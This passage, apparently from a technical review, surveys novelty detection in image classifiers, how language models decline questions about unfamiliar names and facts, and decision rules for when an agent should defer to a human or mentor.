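| ViT-B/16 | Oh and colleagues | 82.4% | 48.1% | 17.8% |

Among the 44 classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*, ConvNeXtV2-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k wrongly accepted the smallest share of NINCO images, 18.4%. The same architecture without that pretraining wrongly accepted 43.0%. By comparison, the two sparse-autoencoder detectors on ViT-B/16 differ by less than 3 points on every collection in the table. The choice of network and training data can therefore matter much more than the choice between two good detectors.

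Rozumnyi and colleagues report still lower shares for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. With the best of 21 detectors for each collection, it wrongly accepted 33.1% of SSB-hard and 1.2% of iNaturalist. But all eight of their ImageNet classifiers wrongly accepted most of the novel images from inside ImageNet, even with the best detector for each classifier. The shares ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained network, to 80.2% for ResNet-50.

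### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarizes a whole ranking, so detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the threshold used in deployment. In Karmacharya and colleagues' comparison on NINCO, the ViM method had an AUROC of 85.7% and relative Mahalanobis had 87.2%. At the 95% threshold, ViM wrongly accepted 60.3% of the novel images and relative Mahalanobis accepted 46.9%.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether the system names familiar inputs correctly, but the open-set classification rate (OSCR) does. For every threshold, it plots the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and names correctly against the share of novel inputs it accepts, and the area under the curve summarizes the result.

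In the hypothetical test with 20 familiar photographs and 5 unknown moths, a threshold of 4 accepts 19 of the photographs and 2 of the moths. If the network misnames the four familiar photographs that have a logit of 4, only 15 of the 20 count as correct at that threshold. The AUROC is 74% either way. The gap between AUROC and OSCR can be large in practice. One of Bahavan and colleagues' networks had an AUROC of 81.8% on the easy birds but an OSCR of 68.3%, partly because it named only 77.3% of familiar birds correctly.

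OSCR still averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. In the paper that introduced the PostMax detector, Steve Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy, a measure closer to how systems are deployed. It is meant for an engineer who must predict a system's accuracy before deploying it. The engineer chooses a threshold using familiar and novel validation images, then keeps it for a test with other novel images. The score is the share of test images the system handles correctly, by naming a familiar one or rejecting a novel one.

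PostMax divides the highest logit by the feature norm and uses extreme value theory to convert the result into a probability. In the invented moth network, the clear photograph of species A has a logit of 6 and a norm of 4.2, which gives 1.41. The unknown moth with A's eyespot and B's band has a logit of 3 and the same norm, so it gets 0.71. But the moth with faint traces of A's markings also gets 1.41, because its logit and norm are smaller by the same factor. PostMax works best when novel inputs have large norms, and *Mahalanobis++* found that whether they do depends on the network and the images.

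Rabinowitz and colleagues used operational accuracy to compare PostMax with other detectors, choosing each threshold on 10,000 familiar photographs and 10,000 from OpenImage-O. On ResNet-50, PostMax did better than the highest softmax probability when the novel images were iNaturalist plants (0.762 versus 0.745) but did worse on NINCO (0.623 versus 0.675). An engineer who had tested only on plants would have picked the worse detector for NINCO. Even operational accuracy allows the engineer to set the threshold using examples of novelty, which the third premise does not.

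### Thresholds that don't transfer

A designer can use familiar data to estimate how often a threshold will raise false alarms, as long as later familiar inputs resemble the ones used to set it, but not to estimate how many novel inputs it will miss. SAID's threshold on ViT-B/16 accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs in every test, but it also wrongly accepts 3.5% of handwritten digits, 15.2% of iNaturalist photographs and 83.8% of SSB-hard images. A designer who had checked it only on digits could greatly underestimate how many other novel inputs it would miss.

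The best internal settings for a detector also depend on the kind of novelty it will encounter. Shin and Kim added their class-specific signal to a Mahalanobis++ score and varied the signal's weight. Detection of far novelty typically peaked at a weight of about 0.25 and then declined, while detection of near novelty kept improving up to about 0.5, and beyond that for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B.

One apparent solution is to train the detector on examples of novel inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the resulting gain carries over to a new source. They fitted one version of each detector on examples that included half of the novel collection used for the test, and another on examples from other collections only.

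The table shows the AUROC of a linear detector fitted to the full feature vector, next to a fixed formula with nothing to fit.

| Familiar data | Trained on the same novel collection | Trained on other novel collections | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent gain on ImageNet disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than the fixed formula. It had learned to recognize particular datasets instead of novelty. This wasn't ordinary overfitting from too many parameters, because when Lee and Kang gave a detector the same 13 measurements and raised its parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the gap between the two tests grew by only 1.6 points.

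The gap depended much more on whether the detector could tell which known class an image was near. With that information, a detector might learn that most images in a plant collection are close to the daisy class, which doesn't help it detect an unfamiliar machine. Measurements that hide which class is which, such as a sorted list of distances, reduced the problem.

Lee and Kang found one setting that transferred without loss, a constant tuned on OpenOOD's validation images. It sets how the detector combines two measurements into a score. The result was measured with AUROC, which doesn't test a cut-off, so it doesn't show that a cut-off would transfer as well.

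A designer with no novel examples can hold out some known classes and treat them as unknown. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that holding out between 50 and 200 ImageNet classes to tune ReAct, the method that caps activations, gave an average AUROC of 86.1% to 86.7% on ResNet-50. The number of held-out classes hardly mattered. But these classes contain ordinary photographs of ordinary objects, so they don't represent other kinds of novelty well. Tematelewo's *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2024) warns that a system trained only to detect unusual objects may struggle with changes in lighting or viewing angle.

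The third premise is therefore only partly right. A designer can use familiar data to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, but the number of misses depends on novel inputs the designer hasn't seen.

### How many flags are right

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but if novel inputs are rare, most flags will still be wrong. If a share π of inputs is novel, and the detector misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the familiar ones, the share of flags that are right is

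π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

On NINCO, SAID flags 5% of familiar inputs as novel (f) and misses 47.8% of novel ones (m). Suppose a system with these error rates receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them novel. It flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and about 52 of the 100 novel ones, so only 52 of its 547 flags are right, or about one in ten.

Even if a detector caught more novel inputs, most of its flags would still be wrong. At the 18.4% miss rate of the best classifier in *Mahalanobis++*, about 14% of flags would be right. Catching all 100 novel inputs would raise that to only 17%, because the 495 false alarms would remain. If the detector caught 52 novel inputs, the threshold would have to accept about 99.5% of familiar inputs for half the flags to be right, but a threshold that loose would miss more novel inputs.

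If 10% of inputs were novel instead of 1%, SAID would catch 522 and raise 450 false alarms, so 54% of its flags would be correct. The share of novel inputs matters as much as the detector, and a designer may not know that share. The 655 novel images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, which people had already screened. Whether one correct flag in ten, the rate when 1% of inputs are novel, is tolerable depends on how much trouble each deferral causes. A taxonomist looking for undescribed moths might accept that rate.

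*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) includes the base rate explicitly. Its model starts with a prior probability that an input is unknown and updates it with the evidence from that input. If the evidence is nine times as likely for an unknown input as for a known one, a prior of 50% gives a 90% probability that the input is unknown, while a prior of 1% gives 8.3%.

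A badly degraded photograph of a known person can land far from every stored face, and the model will then assign a probability close to 1 that the person is unknown. A better prior can't fix this, so Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty when the evidence doesn't point to a particular unknown identity, because a clear photograph of a stranger should point to one. The penalty marks the rejection as unreliable, and someone can then check it or take another photograph.

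Repeated observations can also reduce false alarms. If errors on two photographs of the same insect were independent, flagging it only when both looked novel would leave about 25 false alarms and 27 correct flags in the example. The gain would be smaller in practice because the detector may be wrong about both photographs for the same reason. Tematelewo describes a similar tradeoff for weather stations. A blocked rain gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Network operators can combine several days of data before sending a technician, which prevents wasted trips but delays the repair.

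### What "unknown" means after pretraining

These scores rest on the assumption that the test's unknown classes are new to the network, but pretraining can make this false. SSB-hard takes its unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may already have learned from labeled photographs of them, even though they are missing from its final list of 1,000 classes. Rejecting such an image shows that a detector can recognize when an object is outside the list, but doesn't show that it could do the same for an object its features were never trained on.

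This makes it harder to interpret the drop from 43.0% to 18.4% on NINCO that came with pretraining. The network may have learned better general features from the larger collection, or the collection may have included some of NINCO's objects. Either way, the improvement is useful to someone sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. But 18.4% could be far too optimistic as an estimate of how an agent would handle something new to its whole training history.

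Web-scale pretraining makes the problem harder to check, because few people can search the training data. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unknown. Four detectors reached AUROCs of 84.5% to 88.0% with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but only 48.1% to 64.6% with features from ResNet-50.

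CLIP's training images almost certainly include many frogs and trucks, and ResNet-50's include both too, since they come from ImageNet. Exposure alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models. CLIP's features may separate these objects better in very small photographs. Even with CLIP, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the unknown images would wrongly flag at least 37.6% of the familiar ones.

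Models like CLIP can also classify images without training on the chosen classes, by comparing the image with each class name and picking the closest match. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such vision-language models on the novel images from inside ImageNet. With detectors based only on the known class names, even the best model wrongly accepted 87.0% of them, a higher rate than any of the eight ImageNet classifiers. Broad pretraining therefore doesn't by itself make a model good at recognizing that an object belongs to none of the listed classes.

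A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside the list. Its score is the share of an image's total similarity that belongs to the known names:

s(x) = Σ known e^(similarity/0.01) / Σ all e^(similarity/0.01).

Suppose a picture of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray", the closest known name, and 0.28 to "barb", an added name. If the other names contribute a negligible amount, the known share is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%, and the detector rejects the image. Without the added name, the known share would be 100%.

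This reverses the familiarity hypothesis, because the detector identifies an object as outside the list by matching it to something else the model has learned. The added vocabulary must contain a better match than any name on the list, which is least likely when the object is new to the model as well as to the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this method and a variant that uses names generated by a language model. In every combination of model and detector they tested, at least 51% of the novel images passed as familiar.

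## Language models that decline unless they recognize a name

Engineers add most of the novelty checks described so far to a network that has already been trained. A language model can also learn such a check during training, so that failing to recognize a subject directly changes its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

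The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented name, plays. The model apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. This is a simple form of deference, since it leaves the user to resolve the question.

### The default refusal circuit

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which rewards plausible guesses. When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, as plain text, it continued with "pickleball". Later training (called post-training or fine-tuning) teaches the model to reply as an assistant and avoid such guesses.

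The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network to find out what prevents the guess in a conversation. The substitute describes the network's internal activity with 30 million learned features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. For any question, they could calculate how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed the others and the first word of the reply. They used these calculations to form a hypothesis about the original network, which they tested by changing its activations.

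On the Batkin question, sports-related features push the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder toward an apology. The "can't answer" features get input from features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" features.

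When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The model doesn't recognize Batkin's name, so nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features and it declines to answer.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how inactive features can produce an active signal. Suppose the "can't answer" activation is 4 minus the activation of the known-entity features, with a minimum of zero. Suppose also that the push toward answering is always 2, so the model declines when the "can't answer" activation exceeds 2.

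| Person in the question | Known-entity activation | "Can't answer" activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 0 | 4 | Declines |
| Famous athlete | 5 | 0 | Answers |
| Name the model recognizes, but without the fact requested | 2.5 | 1.5 | Answers |

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, it quite consistently answered chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

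These experiments are good evidence that the features influence the decision, but they don't show that the circuit is complete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activations, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

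### Recognizing Andrej Karpathy without knowing his papers

The circuit responds to whether the subject is familiar, but a user usually wants a particular fact about the subject. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

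When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model declined. The known-answer features were inactive, and the "can't answer" features were active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model invented an answer about him too, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. Suppressing them substantially raised the "can't answer" activation and eventually made the model decline. This corresponds to the third row of the toy version, where halving the known-entity activation to 1.25 would raise "can't answer" to 2.75 and make the model decline.

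The likely explanation is that the model recognized Karpathy's name and this suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Anthropic calls this a misfire of the "known answer" circuit. Without the refusal, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, and a famous deep-learning paper is a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss this error, because the subject is familiar and the model lacks only a fact about it. Lindsey and colleagues traced only this one natural case in detail, so their work shows how such an error can arise but not what share of false answers it explains.

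### Features for known and unknown entities

The idea that models have features for familiar names came from earlier work on smaller, openly available models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (learned weights), to complete facts about each. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

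They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that separate the two groups. For each feature, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown ones. A feature that activates for 90% of known players and 10% of unknown players scores 0.8. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity, which favors features that work for all of them. The highest-ranked features appeared in the middle layers.

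One of these features in the smaller Gemma model responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". This second feature becomes more active when the model doesn't recognize a name, so the signal for an unfamiliar name is not purely a lack of activation.

However, a feature can signal unfamiliarity because other features are inactive. In Haiku, the unfamiliar-name features seem to be on unless familiar-name features suppress them. Such an "unknown" feature indicates that expected activations are missing, in a form that later layers can use more easily. Ferrando and colleagues didn't establish whether Gemma's unknown-entity feature arises the same way. It could also respond directly to something in an odd name, such as a misspelling. When they tested 283 song titles released after the models' training, the unknown-entity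 features responded more often to these, so misspellings can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the features affect behavior, the team asked the chat version of each Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model made it refuse almost 100% of the questions about every kind of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

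These changes were also large, with the team adding vectors about twice as long as the model's own activation vector in the layers concerned. But size alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the team compared these changes with random features added at the same strength. When the team strengthened the unknown-entity feature, Gemma declined to answer even about a well-known basketball player. The corresponding experiment on Haiku had failed to produce that refusal.

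Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature can interfere with recalling facts as well as encourage refusals. Language models use components called attention heads to copy information from one position in a text to another. Some heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known ones.

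The Karpathy case requires a different signal, one that predicts whether the answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an older Gemma model, using only questions that the model had answered. The best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, this feature activates on phrases about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

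### Familiarity that doesn't affect the answer

Whether a model recognizes a name is easy to read from its activations, even when recognition has almost no effect on what the model does. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters, on questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Two simple measures of how a model's activity was spread across units, taken before it began to answer, separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 95% to 100%. They also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking strange.

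Brzezinka then sampled 2,520 answers about the athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The models declined twice and hedged once. They had the information they needed to decline but almost never used it. These models are a clear counterexample to the fourth premise, that an agent acts on the signal.

A model can also recognize a name while knowing little about the person. The smallest model distinguished famous from invented athletes about as well as the largest. Under strict grading, however, the smallest did not answer correctly about any of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest answered correctly about 19. Strict grading required five correct answers out of five and marked as wrong some answers that the length limit had cut short. Under a more lenient standard, which checked only the key facts, the smallest model was correct about 6 athletes and the largest about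 33.

Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be correct was much harder than recognizing the names. The measures of spread did no better than a simple check of the model's uncertainty about its first word. Sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings varied worked better, with an AUROC of up to 87%, but took five times the computation.

### A model that attempts an answer by default

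Declining may not be the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, using ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions are about well-known facts, some are about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest are about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training text ends. Kazei calls a confident wrong answer a confabulation.

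| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff (296) | 140 | 156 | 0 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model refused 147 times, always on questions about events after its cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Its refusals almost always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the date, not the model's uncertainty, usually triggers the refusal. A typical obscure question was who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else.

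Kazei also examined the model's last layer with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers, and strengthening it made the model begin its reply with typical refusal words. No comparable feature marked confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and format. Kazei interprets this to mean that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt made without the necessary fact.

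The failure to find a confabulation feature is weak evidence on its own, because Kazei searched one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary accounted for only half of the variation in the activations. The pattern of refusals is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation. The Academy Awards are a familiar subject, so a circuit like Haiku's might also allow an answer to the 1968 question. The obscure questions may test missing facts more than unfamiliar names.

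A test with invented names suggests that the default is less simple. In *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), the same Qwen3-1.7B answered questions about invented terms and entities as if they were real in only 9% to 33% of cases, depending on the question. It abstained in the rest, although most of these questions had nothing to do with a cutoff date. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *PhantomBench* counts more kinds of reply as abstention, including guessing that the user made a typo. Still, the cutoff is probably not this model's only trigger for declining.

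Kazei's experiments also show that a refusal can be shallow. On questions the model had answered wrongly, pushing its last-layer activations toward refusal made it open with refusal words 97% to 100% of the time at the stronger settings. But only 30% of the replies ended as refusals, because the model usually went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without touching the activations had about the same result. A strong push away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing the refusal didn't bring out hidden knowledge.

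### Whether post-training sets the default

Kazei proposes that post-training determines whether a model tries to answer or declines by default. Results from two other models support this idea. When Llama 3.2 3B didn't correctly answer a question about events after its cutoff, it declined 97.5% of the time, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that finds questions the model confidently gets wrong and teaches it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

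The comparison has two weaknesses. The three models differ in more than one stage of training, and the questions with the high refusal rate again involve dates. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma's developers also used some examples that encourage refusals. The developers apparently did not choose these examples by testing what the model gets wrong, so the difference may lie in how closely the refusal examples match the gaps in each model's knowledge.

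Other evidence fits the view that the two stages of training play different roles. Ferrando and colleagues took their entity features from a dictionary trained on the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The same features controlled refusals in the conversational version. The base model had already learned to distinguish familiar names, so post-training could connect that distinction to refusal. In the Bielik models, post-training seems to have left this connection almost unused.

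A more direct test is to train the same model in different ways. Fu, Wu and colleagues did this with seven models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and used the probability it assigned to "yes" relative to "no" to predict whether its answer would be right.

Teaching the models new facts made all seven more accurate but weakened this judgment in six. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC fell from 73.9% to 51.9%, close to chance, while its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Then training the model to judge its own answers raised the AUROC to 79.0%, with accuracy nearly unchanged at 50%. At 32 billion parameters, fact training lowered the AUROC only from 81.9% to 79.3%.

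These results support the view that post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's ability to judge what it knows. They also mean this judgment can go out of date. If a developer updates a model's knowledge without separately training its judgment, the model can end up declining questions it can now answer, or answering questions it still can't. However, the study measures an explicit yes-or-no judgment, and a model could judge well when asked but still guess at answers it doesn't know when it isn't asked.

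### When the signal to abstain comes too late

Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that, early in their processing, many lean toward answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among words that could begin an answer with the highest among words that could begin a refusal. The model leans toward answering if the answer logit is higher. This initial lean matched what the model went on to do in about 98% of cases.

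The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. In one collection, each unanswerable question lacks a document needed to answer it. The difference between the logits separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 81.1%, so the models contained information about which questions were unanswerable. But they still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

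Each layer's components add something to the final logits, so the researchers could trace the difference through the network. The difference shifted toward answering over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Components that favored abstaining mostly acted later. If the early components add 6 to the difference and the later ones subtract 4, the result still favors answering by 2, despite a substantial signal to abstain.

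This pattern is closer to Kazei's account of attempting by default than to the circuit in Haiku. The two accounts may also apply to different problems. An unanswerable question can be about something familiar, in which case a feature for unknown names wouldn't help. Nguyen and colleagues traced whole components and their effect on the final logits, while the work on Haiku traced individual features. A default at one level may not appear at the other.

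The information could support better decisions than the models made. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of the components they had identified, a median of 5.2% of the total. It raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same approach improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.3 points on new sets of questions.

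### Tests of abstention

Several benchmarks measure whether language models abstain when they should. AbstentionBench, from 2025, pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark's six reasons a question can be unanswerable, which include missing context. No model can answer a question that lacks necessary context, however much it knows. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks classify the question rather than the reason a particular model can't answer it. They therefore reveal little about whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

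*PhantomBench* comes closer to testing unfamiliarity. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appear in a very large collection of text. They tested 21 models. The six that answered the full set treated the invented terms and names as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether they existed, and in 33.4% when asked what they meant.

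The gap was much wider for some models. On a smaller set of invented terms, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, set to low reasoning, made this mistake on 4.1% of questions about existence and 54.8% of questions about meaning. A model can have the information that a term is unfamiliar and still accept a user's assumption that it is real. Other differences in wording also matter. Llama 3.1 8B made the mistake on 0.9% of questions about dates, compared with 14.3% of questions about existence.

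Larger models didn't reliably decline more often. When asked what invented terms meant, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 26.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one 50.9%. If the two had similar post-training, as models in one family usually do, then post-training alone doesn't determine how often a model declines. A larger model might have more partial associations with the pieces of an invented name, which could act like the weak recognition of Karpathy, but Jung and Gonen didn't test this.

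The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success came from general caution. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 still contained false information about something related.

The strongest models in *PhantomBench* are from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers newer models and tests their knowledge of difficult facts. Each correct answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts one, and refusals don't count. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

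The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking, a model with about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

Two leading models illustrate different policies on when to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers correct, and a net score of 46. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

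Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini has the higher net score because each wrong answer cancels one correct answer. Claude's policy would be better if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a correct answer did good.

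## When an agent should defer and whether agents do

An agent that can pass a decision to someone else faces the same tradeoff as a model that can decline a question. The fourth premise holds only if deferring in response to a novelty signal works better than proceeding and agents actually defer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100 and asking for help causes a loss of 1. An agent that acts with an error probability of p has an expected loss of 100p, so it should ask whenever p is above 1%. In general, if a mistake causes a loss of L and deferring causes a loss of c, the agent should defer when p > c/L.

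*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. In the paper's example, there are two possible labels, and the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for declining. The classifier should answer when one label has a probability above 80% and decline otherwise. It should answer at 88% just as it would at 96%, so it only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%.

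Deciding when to defer is harder when mistakes are more serious. If the agent should defer whenever its probability of error exceeds 1%, it has to distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%. That takes a record of hundreds of similar cases, which doesn't exist for a novel input.

Chow's rule also treats the loss from deferring, c, as fixed, although the person who receives the decision can be wrong too. If that person errs with probability q, the agent should defer when pL > c + qL. In the example, an agent with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of 5 if it acts and 2 if it defers to a human with a 1% chance of error, so it should defer. If the human's chance of error were also 5%, deferring would only add c to the expected loss. Researchers working on learning to defer train systems to make this comparison, which requires estimating the recipient's errors as well as the system's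 own.

### Why novelty is not the chance of error

A novelty score doesn't measure p. An agent that counts the moths in a trap can count an unknown species as easily as a common one, so it has no reason to ask about the unknown one. An agent that picks mushrooms may have a 3% chance of confusing an edible species with a poisonous one, even after seeing thousands of examples of each. Neither species is novel, but if a mistake has a loss of 100 and asking has a loss of 1, the expected loss from not asking is 3, so the agent should ask.

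Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule for classifiers that face both problems. The best policy is to reject an input x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max P_in(y | x)) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

Here, max P_in(y | x) is the probability of the most likely label if the input is familiar. P_in(x) and P_out(x) are the densities of familiar and novel inputs at x. The constant c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting a novel one. When c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. When c_in and c_out add up to 1, the formula depends only on the density ratio, so it becomes pure novelty detection.

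The table applies the formula to four invented inputs, with both costs set to 0.05. The classifier rejects an input when the two terms add up to more than 0.05.

| Input | Chance of error if familiar | Density ratio, novel to familiar | Error term + novelty term | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 0.1 | 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023 | Accept |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 0.1 | 0.360 + 0.005 = 0.365 | Reject |
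| Novel, confidently labeled | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 + 0.500 = 0.501 | Reject |
| Slightly doubtful and slightly unusual | 4% | 0.5 | 0.036 + 0.025 = 0.061 | Reject |

A detector that used only one of the terms would accept the last input and miss either the ambiguous input or the novel one. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that relying on the highest softmax probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. If an image fits ten known classes equally well, softmax gives each class 10%, whether the chance that the image belongs to an unknown class is 1% or 99%.

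Even the combined rule is only a partial guide for an agent. It requires the density of novel inputs, which a designer usually has to guess. It also assigns the same penalty, c_out, to every novel input the classifier accepts, so accepting the harmless moth is penalized as heavily as accepting an unknown mushroom on someone's plate.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

Several theorists have asked whether an agent can learn in a dangerous environment if it may consult a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a long series of situations and either acts or asks for help in each. At each step it has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and it aims to keep the product of these probabilities high. Small risks compound quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only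 a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

The agent never observes its payoffs, so it learns only from what the mentor does when asked. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

In this formula, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in that situation. L is now a constant that limits how quickly the mentor's advice for one situation can become less safe when applied to more distant ones. If L is 0.5 and two situations are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point.

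An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent measures the distance from its current situation to the nearest earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then, to give the learning algorithm feedback. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

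Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that the total risk the agent adds, compared with the mentor, is at most L times the threshold times the expected number of mistakes. If L is 0.5, the threshold is 0.01 and the expected number of mistakes is 10, the added risk is at most 0.05.

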